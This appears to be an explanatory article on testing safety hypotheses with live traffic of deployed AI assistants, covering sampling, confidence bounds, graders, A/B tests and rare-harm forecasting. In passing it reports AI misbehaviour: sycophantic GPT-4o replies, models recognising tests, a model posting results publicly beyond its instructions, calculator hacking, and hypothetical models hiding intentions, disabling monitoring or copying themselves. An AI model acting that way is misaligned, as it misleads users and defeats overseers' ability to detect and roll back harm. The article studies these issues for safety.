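# Testing Safety Hypotheses on Live Users of Deployed AI Systems

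## What monitoring a deployed AI system means and when it becomes a test

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring a released AI system while people use it. In much of this work, engineers track errors, outages and complaints and fix what breaks, as they would for any online service. Some monitoring is closer to a clinical trial, because the company states a claim about harm and tests it with evidence from real conversations.

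The definitions here come from Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March as report AI 800-4. They held three workshops with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers. They count a system as deployed once it goes into "at least partial working operation", so a version that one user in a hundred receives is already deployed. They count any measurement from then on as monitoring, whether continuous or occasional. The system includes the model, the instructions the developer gives it, the tools it can use and the safeguards around it.

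Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether the service is steady), human factors (how people and the system interact), security (attacks and misuse), compliance (laws and rules) and large-scale impacts (wide effects on people's lives). Safety spans several of these categories and has none of its own. Monitoring practice is still new, and one workshop participant complained that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

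Suppose a chat assistant handles 10 million conversations a day, and its developer suspects that a new version agrees too readily with users' false beliefs. If a user writes that antibiotics cure flu, for example, the new version might confirm it. Researchers call excessive agreement and flattery "sycophancy."

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Tests before release had generally looked good, but none of those required for launch tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, monitored early use over the weekend, and had concluded by Sunday that the model's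 behaviour fell short. On Monday it began rolling users back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why tests before release leave questions open

A test can only find failures that its prompts provoke, and no team can write prompts for everything that millions of people will ask. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how researchers got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. Rare failures are even harder to find. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) considers a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A trial run of one million conversations would probably miss it, but an assistant that handles 10 million conversations a day would produce it about once a day.

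The prompts in a typical test are also unlike ordinary use. Developers write them by hand, generate them, or pick them because they have caused trouble before. Such prompts can show that a model can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often users will encounter the failure. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI checked this on the company's own collection of difficult prompts. For misbehaviours whose frequency in ChatGPT had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, results on those prompts correctly predicted whether the frequency rose or fell 54 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

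Models can also recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently when they do. The clues can be as obvious as an exam-style question. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, its score will overstate how careful it is in ordinary use.

Even a good test describes a system only as it was when tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), points out that today's evaluations rely on the model learning nothing from its users between updates. A model that kept learning in use would drift away from the version that was evaluated. Leading systems do not yet learn this way at scale, but developers already rewrite instructions and add tools even when the model stays the same, and users find new things to ask. The same prompt can also produce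 different answers at different times.

### Watching, measuring and experimenting

NIST's definition of monitoring is wide enough to hold three activities that need different methods and support different conclusions.

Monitoring means looking for faults, including ones nobody has thought of. For example, an engineer might notice that complaints about the assistant have doubled overnight, read some of the conversations and find the assistant endorsing obvious errors. She can act before she knows how common the fault is, because one bad enough conversation can justify a repair. OpenAI was monitoring in this sense during that weekend in April 2025.

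Measuring starts with a safety hypothesis, a claim about harm or its prevention that specifies what someone will measure and what result would refute it. For the assistant, the hypothesis might be that the new version endorses a user's false belief in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. The developer then samples conversations from live traffic, meaning the chats and tasks that real users bring, and labels them. At this scale, the labelling is usually done by a grader, a second model or classifier that marks conversations for a defined behaviour. This is passive monitoring because it doesn't change the answers anyone receives.

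In one real case, Williams and colleagues registered in advance the claim that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a rate of about 0.003 per cent. They then audited conversations with the model GPT-5.4 and found no new kind. The threshold makes the claim refutable, but at 10 million conversations a day, a new misbehaviour could still occur almost 300 times daily without contradicting it. The result also depends on the audit's ability to detect new kinds of misbehaviour, and the evidence for that ability comes from a single, fairly common misbehaviour in an earlier model.

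Experimenting means changing what some users receive in order to learn from the difference. The usual live experiment is an A/B test, in which the developer randomly assigns users to one of two versions. Experiments raise stronger questions of consent than reading logs does, because some people get answers they would not otherwise have had.

A team can use the same log to watch for faults or to measure how common they are, and can easily confuse the two. Suppose the assistant's log for Monday holds each conversation with the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The team sorts by thumbs-down, reads the 200 angriest conversations and finds 60 in which the assistant endorsed a false belief. This shows that the fault exists, but not that it occurs in 30 per cent of all conversations, because people who complain are not typical users. Complaints may even underrepresent sycophancy, since a user whose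 mistake the assistant has just confirmed is often pleased. OpenAI has acknowledged that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies, so complaints could fall as the harm grows.

To test the claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000, the team must draw conversations at random, regardless of users' opinions of them, and must set the limit and the grader's instructions before looking. It should also use Tuesday's log, because Monday's conversations prompted the suspicion and so cannot count as independent evidence for it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) traces this kind of error to teams that start with the data they have rather than the decision they face. A measure that detects failures very well may still be unsuitable for ranking two systems.

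### Rates, bounds, errors and control groups

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 random conversations from Tuesday and find 8 in which the new version endorsed a false belief. The rate, or prevalence, is 0.08 per cent. A rate can mislead if it is reported without saying what it is a share of. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) reported sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of the conversations in which people asked the AI assistant Claude for personal guidance. Those conversations made up about 6 per cent of the sample, so the same cases amount to roughly half a per cent of all the conversations in it.

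The 0.08 per cent is below the limit of 0.1 per cent, but it does not establish the claim, because another 10,000 conversations might have held 5 cases, or 13. A 95% upper confidence bound accounts for this chance variation. The team calculates it from the sample by a method that, over many repeated samples, gives a bound at or above the true rate at least 95 times in 100. For 8 cases in 10,000 conversations, the bound is about 0.14 per cent, so the true rate could well exceed the limit. For 80 cases in 100,000, the observed rate is the same, but the bound falls to about 0.096 per cent, and the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that the version meets the limit.

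That calculation assumes correct labels, but a grader can flag a harmless conversation (a false alarm) or fail to flag a harmful one (a missed case). If the true rate is 0.08 per cent, the assistant's 10 million daily conversations include 8,000 harmful ones. A grader that catches 90 per cent of them finds 7,200 and misses 800. If it also flags 1 per cent of the harmless conversations, it adds about 100,000 false alarms. Only one flag in fifteen is then correct, and counting flags would give a rate thirteen times too high. The developer can make the same mistakes about a whole version, by withdrawing a harmless one or keeping a harmful one.

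Suppose the rate was 0.08 per cent in the old version's last week and 0.12 per cent in the new version's first. The new version may have caused the rise, or a rumour may have spread that week, so that more people arrived with a false belief to confirm. Such drift is common. For the typical misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' instructions complicate that comparison. A control group of users who keep the old version over the same days can help separate these explanations. If their rate also climbs to 0.12 per cent, the new version did not cause the rise. Random assignment matters because users who volunteer for the new version may differ from those who keep the old one.

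Anthropic's study shows that without a control group, it is hard to tell what caused an improvement. After Anthropic added training material aimed at reducing sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. But much else had changed between the two models, and Anthropic said it could not tell how much of the improvement came from the new material.

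### Who can monitor, and what each can see

Laws and standards usually place the main duty to monitor on the organisations that develop, provide or deploy a system, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). These organisations also hold the relevant records. The developer of a chat assistant, for example, can see the conversations in its own product, which version produced each answer and, in many cases, the reasoning the model wrote before answering. But its view is incomplete. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files.

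A business customer, such as a bank that builds its help desk on the developer's model, sees its own users' conversations and sometimes what happened afterward, but it rarely sees how the developer trained the model. The developer may know little about the help desk. Rao and colleagues cite earlier findings that developers do not learn how business customers use their models unless the customers monitor that use and report what they find, and that privacy promises to those customers can block this exchange of information.

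*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) places regulators' access between partial and full, with the power to review documents or logs. When a system is sold to the public, regulators also hear about it from users, researchers and the press, regardless of what the company discloses. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators get no such reports about a system that a company uses only internally.

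Outside researchers mostly study an assistant by typing prompts and reading the replies. They can show that it will endorse a false belief, but not how often it does so for real users. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, contrasts this with social media, where researchers could at least collect what a platform displayed on public profiles. Only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation, so outsiders must persuade users to donate their conversations or the company to open its records. Users can report a bad answer, but each sees only their own conversations. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, point out that a system can also affect people who never use it, such as a job applicant who suffers discrimination. These people may never learn that an AI system was involved.

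For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, there may be no central log. Where a log exists, the company with the best evidence usually also has the most to lose from a bad result. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* nevertheless argues against excluding the operator, because many systems could then not be rigorously evaluated. It proposes instead that evaluation contracts require the operator to disclose how it collected the data, defined each measure and calculated its figures.

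## Which safety hypotheses live use can test

The worry that "the new version is too agreeable" is too vague to test, because no result would show it to be wrong. It leaves open what counts as agreeing, how much is too much and what the developer would do about it. To turn it into a safety hypothesis, the developer has to specify the behaviour, the unit to count, the comparison, the smallest difference that matters and the result that would change the decision.

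"Agreeable" could mean praising weak poems, approving rash plans or confirming errors. Errors are the easiest to check, so the developer of the chat assistant might define the behaviour as endorsing a user's false factual claim. The grader's instructions then have to cover awkward cases, such as a user who is joking, or a reply that ignores the false claim and answers the rest of the message. If ignoring the claim counts as endorsement one week but not the next, the measured rate will change even though the assistant has not. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, therefore gives the grading instructions their own version number, separate from the system's.

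The unit matters because the same events can produce very different rates. If a user repeats a false belief in five messages of one conversation and the assistant agrees each time, that counts as five bad replies, one bad conversation and one affected user. If 1 conversation in 1,000 goes wrong and each user has ten conversations a week, the share of users affected in a week could be close to 1 per cent if the failures fall on different people, or 0.1 per cent if they fall repeatedly on the same people. Even "a conversation" needs a definition. In Zhao's example of a billing help desk, it starts with a new dispute and ends with an adequate answer, a referral to staff, the customer giving up or a limit on the number of turns. The developer has to say which of those endings count as failures.

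"Too agreeable" also implies a comparison, whether with a fixed limit, the old version or what a competent person would have said. If the decision is whether to roll back, the old version is the natural choice, because users would get that instead.

With enough conversations, a test will detect differences that nobody would act on, so the developer needs to name the smallest difference that matters. Say the old version endorses false beliefs in 0.08 per cent of conversations. The developer might decide to withdraw a new version that is better in other ways only if this rate rises by at least 0.02 percentage points, or 2,000 more conversations a day across the whole service. Statistics cannot supply this threshold, because setting it means weighing a harm against a benefit. The threshold largely determines how many conversations the test will need.

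The hypothesis might now be that, in the week after release, the share of conversations in which the model endorses a user's false claim is at most 0.02 percentage points higher for the new version than for the old one over the same days. The developer calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference, which is a range of values compatible with the data. If the whole interval lies below 0.02 points, the new version stays, and if the whole interval lies above, users go back to the old one. If the interval includes 0.02, the test is inconclusive, and the developer should have chosen in advance which version users get in that case. Otherwise, a team that wants to keep its release can describe an inconclusive test as "no evidence of harm".

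A developer usually needs to test more than one hypothesis. A version that disputed every claim would easily pass this test, so the developer should also check how often the assistant disputes true claims.

Zhao gives a complete claim for the billing help desk. The company accepts a given version only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of a serious failure in one billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%. Zhao specifies the customers, version, unit and severity in the claim, which lapses after a stated period or when changes exceed a stated limit. The 2.5% threshold is only illustrative, and Zhao offers the approach as a research programme that still needs validation.

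### Six kinds of hypothesis

Most worries about a deployed system lead to one of six kinds of hypothesis, and the table gives an example of each. Shadow running, one of the designs in the table, means running a new model or safeguard on live traffic while users still receive the old one's output.

| What the hypothesis is about | Example | Evidence that would refute it | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
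| How often a behaviour occurs | The assistant endorses a false belief in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations | A confidence interval that lies wholly above 0.1 per cent | Passive monitoring of a random sample |
| Whether one version is worse than another | The new version does so at most 0.02 percentage points more often than the old | An interval for the difference that lies wholly above 0.02 points | A/B test |
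| Whether use changes people | After four weeks, users of the new version check doubtful claims as often as users of the old | Users of the new version check clearly less often, by a margin set in advance | Random assignment, with the same people followed for weeks |
| Whether a safeguard catches harm without blocking ordinary requests | A filter stops at least 90 per cent of requests for help with explosives and blocks fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary ones | Clear evidence that it misses more than a tenth of the harmful requests, or blocks too many ordinary ones | Shadow running, with human review of requests the filter passed as well as those it flagged |
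| Whether laboratory results hold in use | The live rate is within a factor of two of the rate predicted before release | A live rate clearly outside that range | A recorded prediction, then the same measurement on live traffic |
| Whether a harm is absent | The assistant never gives a user working instructions for a nerve agent | One confirmed case | Grading of as much traffic as possible, together with tests built to provoke the harm |

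A claim about frequency holds only for a particular mix of people and requests. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 per cent on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two. A random sample of live traffic has the right mix for the week in which the developer drew it. A list of known faults, however long, does not show how often each fault occurs in use. Zhao also cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults would each appear about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent ten times as many.

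Changes in people are harder to observe than changes in replies. Each reply may look harmless, and the evidence may be in what users do after the conversation ends. Rao and colleagues list these feedback loops between people and AI systems among the things that are hard for monitors to capture.

A safeguard can fail by letting harm through or by blocking ordinary requests, so a log that records only "four mistakes in 50,000 decisions" is of little use without the number of each kind. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied this problem for monitors that can override a self-driving car. They found that assessors who read the log cautiously to allow for missing detail could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also point out that a safe outcome after the car brakes does not show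 that it needed to brake. Similarly, once a filter has blocked a request, nobody sees what the assistant would have answered. In shadow running, the new filter records its decision without acting on it, so reviewers can read the reply that followed.

Small changes can keep a laboratory result from holding in real use. Zhao cites experiments in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Such experiments show that test scores are fragile, but they do not measure how often real users write in the format that causes trouble. Researchers can test laboratory work fairly by recording a prediction and checking it against live use. Williams and colleagues registered the claim that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than assuming that every misbehaviour would continue at the previous model's rate. The forecasts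 did better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average, so the data did not support the claim.

### Why absence is so hard to show

A single counterexample refutes the claim that a system never does something, but no number of conversations without one can confirm it. A developer can at most claim that the behavior occurs less often than a certain rate, calculated from the number of those conversations.

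Call the true rate *p*, and assume for the moment that each conversation is independent of the others and that the grader misses nothing. A single conversation is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* conversations are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

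(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and the bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a developer finds no cases in *n* conversations, it can exclude rates above about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100,000 clean conversations, the developer can exclude only rates above 0.003 per cent. Excluding a rate of one in 10 million takes 30 million clean conversations, or 37.5 million if the grader catches only 80 per cent of cases. One confirmed case raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so even with a grader that catches every case, the developer would need 47 million conversations, with no second case, to exclude the same rate.

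At 10 million conversations a day, the assistant reaches 30 million in three days, while a company with 10,000 a day would need more than eight years. Even with enough conversations, other difficulties remain. If the grader wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 10,000, the 30 million will produce 3,000 false alarms, and someone has to check each one because a single real case changes the answer. The test also exposes users to harm. If the true rate is one in 10 million, about three users on average would encounter the harm while the developer collected the evidence. That may be acceptable when the harm is a wrong belief about flu, but not when it involves a nerve agent.

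The assumption of independence can fail too. If the 100,000 clean conversations came from 10,000 people with ten conversations each, and susceptible people meet the harm every time while other users never do, the developer has made only 10,000 independent observations. The bound is then 0.03 per cent, ten times higher. Real cases usually lie between this case and full independence. Zhao warns that 2,000 related responses can carry much less information than 2,000 independent trials, and that ignoring this makes a result look more precise than it is.

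Such complications raised the bound in Williams and colleagues' search for new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They sampled about 700,000 conversations, for which the rule of three would give a bound of about 0.0004 per cent. But they assumed only that their audit would catch any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times, not that it would notice one from a single example. They also allowed for up to ten different new behaviours, any of which the audit might miss by chance. With these allowances, the lowest rate they could exclude was 0.0029 per cent, almost seven times the rule-of-three bound.

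### What engineers already knew

Safety engineers met this limit long before chat assistants existed. In "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered software whose failure could be catastrophic, such as an airliner's flight controls. A common target for such software is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this from operation alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

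Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a clean record predicts little. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees *t* hours without a failure should put the chance of another *s* clean hours at *t*/(*t* + *s*), so the chance of repeating the record is only one half. After 30 million clean conversations with the assistant, there is an even chance that the next 30 million will be clean, and about a 9 per cent chance that all of the next month's 300 million will be. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), which cites them, adds that a clean record is in practice the only kind of data an operator will ever have on the worst failures.

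Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

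A popular assistant passes 275 million conversations in four weeks, so volume is less of a problem for its developer than for a car maker. However, the system doesn't stay the same for long enough. Zhao counts the model, its instructions, the documents it retrieves, its filters and its request routing as parts of the system under assessment, and a change to any of them can weaken evidence collected earlier. For example, OpenAI's agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025 was in full use for only a few days.

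Ruling out a failure rate also takes far fewer trials than measuring it. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials without a failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating the same rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10 million trials. A developer who wants to know whether a rare harm has doubled needs the larger number of trials.

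### Adding what was known beforehand

The rule of three uses only the clean run. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that a confidence statement of this kind measures how severely the test would have challenged an unreliable system, not the probability that the system is reliable. A Bayesian calculation gives that probability by starting from a "prior", a description of what the assessor believed before the test, and updating it with the evidence. However, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, the answer is very sensitive to details of the prior that the assessor has no good reason to choose.

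Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and others developed for safety-critical software, is meant to remove that freedom. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10 million". Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

For a clean run, the calculation is short. Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and suppose the developer wants to claim that it is at most some higher rate *r*. In the least favourable prior, the "good" possibility sits right at ε, and all the remaining belief sits just above *r*, where a clean run is easiest to get by luck. After *n* clean conversations, the confidence in the claim is

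θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *r*)ⁿ]

Suppose ε is one in 10 million and *r* is one in a million. The rule of three requires 3 million clean conversations to support this claim at the 95 per cent level. With a prior confidence of 90 per cent, the conservative method reaches 95 per cent after about 830,000. With a prior confidence of 50 per cent, it needs almost 3.3 million, more than the rule of three. The two methods do not mean quite the same thing by 95 per cent, but the comparison shows that the saving comes from the high prior confidence. The smaller number is therefore justified only if the developer had good grounds for the 90 per cent. For a nuclear protection system, the grounds may be a simple design and years of experience with similar ones. Nobody has a comparable basis for a large language model, whose inner workings remain poorly understood.

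*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights, while the test flights before an aircraft is certified might number only a thousand. Those tests cannot support confidence in an aircraft type over its whole life. They may support it for the first six months with a small fleet, and those six months then become evidence for the next six with a larger one. Bishop and colleagues have since turned this "bootstrapping" into a formal method for self-driving cars, according to Salako and Muhammad. The method requires later use to resemble earlier use, which is doubtful if an AI assistant's first users are enthusiasts and its later ones are not.

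Developers would also like to carry a good record over from one version or group of users to the next. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much this helps when a self-driving car moves to a somewhat easier setting. With 200 clean trials in the new setting, conservative confidence was 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 clean trials from the old setting raised it to about 89.9 per cent. More old trials would have added little, because the upper limit depended on the initial assumptions, including how confident the assessor was that the new setting was no worse.

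### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for more information in conversations where the model hadn't failed. The same prompt can produce different replies, so one that gets a safe reply today may get a harmful one once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call the chance of a harmful reply the prompt's elicitation probability. It measures how close the model came to failing, which can't be seen from a single safe reply.

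Small risks add up over many conversations. If each of 10 million conversations has a one-in-10-million risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent, although no single prompt looks dangerous. But often a few prompts account for most of the risk, so Jones and colleagues focused on how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

They measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to prompts too rare to have appeared. On this line, the expected −ln *p* of the highest-scoring prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

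Suppose, for example, that 1 test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. The values of −ln *p* are 9.2 and 6.9, so the factor is 0.75 for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Two more tenfold increases give the worst prompt in 100,000 a value of 6.9 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 3.9, which is a probability of about 2 per cent. A developer who had seen no harmful reply in testing would then expect one prompt in 100,000 to produce one about once in every fifty attempts.

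Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on prompts that another model had written to extract instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological substances from Claude models. The misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. In their main tests of worst-prompt forecasts, the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical prompts. Underestimates matter most here because they can lead a developer to think a model is safer than it is. Most of these experiments tracked the probability of one harmful sentence, which is easy to compute, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any reply that contained a telltale keyword. Its forecasts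 of whether the worst prompt's probability of producing such a reply would exceed one half were correct 75 per cent of the time.

The forecasts assume that live prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who change their approach after each refusal break this assumption, as do ordinary users who find new things to ask. The straight line may also bend. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most a thousandfold increase, but going from 1,000 test prompts to one day of the assistant's traffic is a ten-thousandfold increase. They expected the line to hold beyond the range they checked, but had no data there.

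Later researchers have mostly tried to produce rare failures on purpose and then correct for having done so. Kim and colleagues used school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers, and found that failures clustered. On one problem, 82 per cent of the errors by the model gpt-oss-20b came when a certain fraction was 2/7. Their method finds which values cause trouble and samples those more often. It then gives each failure less weight, so a failure on a problem sampled a hundred times too often counts as a hundredth of a failure. In the best case, this cut the number of runs by a factor of 156. But they knew exactly how common each problem was, because they had generated the problems themselves, and they left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to study. A developer looking for a harm that has never occurred in live traffic doesn't know how common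 each input is and has no failures from that traffic to study.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same correction to replies instead of prompts. They alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe copy, collect harmful replies from the copy, and weight each reply by the original's probability of writing it divided by the copy's. If the copy gives a certain reply one time in ten and the original one time in a million, that reply counts for one hundred-thousandth. This gives the risk for a given prompt, but to get the risk for a day's traffic, the developer still has to know which prompts users will send.

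The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only a model's replies. It generates prompts, keeps those that led to the most extreme behaviour, tries similar ones and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth and a fifth of the final set crosses the danger threshold, the estimated probability of crossing it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. Eshra and colleagues applied the method to 12 models, with as few as 200 replies per estimate, but only to measure excessively long or repetitive replies. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, and they say their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

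None of these methods lets a developer rule out a harm. They are more useful for deciding where to look, and live traffic can then test the forecasts for behaviours that occur often enough to be counted. Jones and colleagues suggest also running the forecast during deployment. A rising elicitation probability among live prompts would warn the developer before the first harmful reply, and the developer could check each week whether the forecast's trend line still fits the traffic.

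### Harm that never shows up in the count

All these calculations assume that the person or model grading a harmful conversation can see that it is harmful, but some harm appears only later. A user who describes a symptom and gets false reassurance may seem satisfied, and the consequence may appear in a clinic months later. By then the developer has probably replaced the version that gave the advice, and nobody has kept a comparable group of users on it. Likewise, a one-week test of the agreeable assistant could find no difference in users' behaviour, even if a year of having their mistakes confirmed would make them worse at taking criticism.

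Other harm falls on people outside the conversation. If a landlord asks for a firm letter accusing a tenant of damage, and the tenant did nothing, the log shows a competently drafted letter and no sign of the harm. Rao and colleagues limit their definition of monitoring to the system and whatever interacts with it directly, which leaves wider social and economic effects to other kinds of research. Random assignment does not solve this problem and can hide it. Suppose people using the new version spread a false rumour that the assistant has confirmed, and people using the old version come to believe it. The harm then rises in both groups, and the difference between them understates the new version's effect.

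Reading conversations one at a time will not reveal some harms, however many are read. If a user copies a wrong dose from the screen and never comes back, the log looks the same as if the question had been answered well. Someone planning misuse can split a task among several accounts so that each conversation looks harmless. The developer can find some of these cases by asking users later, studying accounts together, or collecting reports from hospitals and other outside bodies.

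Live use has an advantage over laboratory tests for studying a model that conceals its behaviour, because real conversations contain few signs of a test. Williams and colleagues found explicit mentions of being evaluated in GPT-5.2's written reasoning in only 0.018 per cent of live conversations, and reasoning about how its work was overseen in 0.12 per cent, or about 1 in 800. These figures depend on the model's written reasoning, and the researchers caution that future models may reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions.

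A model could also treat live use as being watched, which would be correct for a monitored assistant. The rule of three requires the chance of failure to be the same in the conversations the developer checks as in those it wants to make claims about. A random sample ensures this when failures are accidents, but not when a model behaves well because it expects a check or is waiting for an opportunity that ordinary users never give it. Thirty million clean conversations would then put a limit only on how often the model misbehaves when it expects to be caught.

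## When a failed test would cost too much

A clear hypothesis does not entitle a developer to test it on people. If the hypothesis is false, the developer may find out because people were harmed, possibly including some who never used the assistant. Before exposing anyone to the new version, the developer should estimate how much harm the test would do if that version were as bad as feared.

A simple estimate multiplies four quantities:

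expected harm = conversations per day × chance of harm in each × severity × days until detection and rollback

Suppose that in 1 of 50,000 conversations, the new version of the chat assistant tells a user to stop taking a medicine they need. The developer gives it to 1% of users, so it handles 100,000 of the 10 million daily conversations and gives this advice about twice a day. If the developer takes three days to detect the problem and roll back the new version, the test produces about 6 cases. If every user had the new version, the same three days would produce about 600.

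Multiplying the expected number of cases by their average severity gives the expected harm. If each case causes four days of illness on average, the small test would cause 24 days of illness and the full release 2,400. These totals are averages, so the actual harm could be greater. With 6 cases expected in the small test, there is about a 4 per cent chance of more than 10.

### Choosing the numbers

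Nobody knows the chance of harm before the test, so a cautious developer assumes the highest rate consistent with the existing evidence. By the rule of three, 15,000 test conversations without harm rule out only rates above 1 in 5,000. At that rate, there would be 60 cases instead of 6, and 6,000 instead of 600.

A forecast can also be badly wrong. Williams and colleagues used deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model writes new replies to past conversations, to study a form of cheating they call calculator hacking. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2. With an error of that size, a developer who expected the small test to produce 5 cases would get more than 100.

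The number of days is easy to underestimate because it includes the time between the first harm and the first alarm. It also depends on how many people the test exposes. Suppose one case in ten reaches the developer as a complaint, staff act on the third complaint, and rollback then takes a day. On average, 30 cases occur before staff act, whatever the traffic. At 100,000 conversations a day, those 30 cases take 15 days to occur and rollback adds 2 more, for a total of 32. At 10 million a day, they take less than four hours, but rollback adds 200, for a total of 230. The larger test therefore has 100 times the traffic but causes only about seven times as many cases. The developer can recover much of the small test's lost advantage by grading every conversation in it instead of waiting for complaints.

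### Where the formula fails

Rolling back a model can't take back what users have already received. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a mild example. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI told a model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model also submitted them to a public contest for training small language models. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Closing the page would have been just as ineffective if the model had published instructions for a nerve agent.

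*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) distinguishes endurable harms, which people can recover from or cope with, from terminal ones. For one person, a terminal harm could be death, permanent severe brain injury or life in prison. The formula adds both kinds together. If the developer counts a death as 10,000 days of illness, a version that causes one death but prevents 10,001 days of colds counts as a net benefit. Many people would reject that exchange, so a developer should set a separate limit for terminal harms.

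The formula also leaves out harm that spreads. Suppose each case leads on average to *R* further cases, and each of those leads to *R* more. If *R* is below 1, the expected total is the original number divided by 1 − *R*, so 6 cases become 12 when *R* is 0.5 and 60 when it is 0.9. If *R* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit under this model. Rollback stops only the first generation of cases, because a false rumour, for example, can keep spreading among people who have never used the assistant.

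Finally, the number of days matters only if someone can still end the test. If a system could disable its monitoring or copy itself to computers the developer doesn't control, the developer might be unable to roll it back. Exposing fewer users would not solve this, because a single failure could be enough to prevent a rollback.

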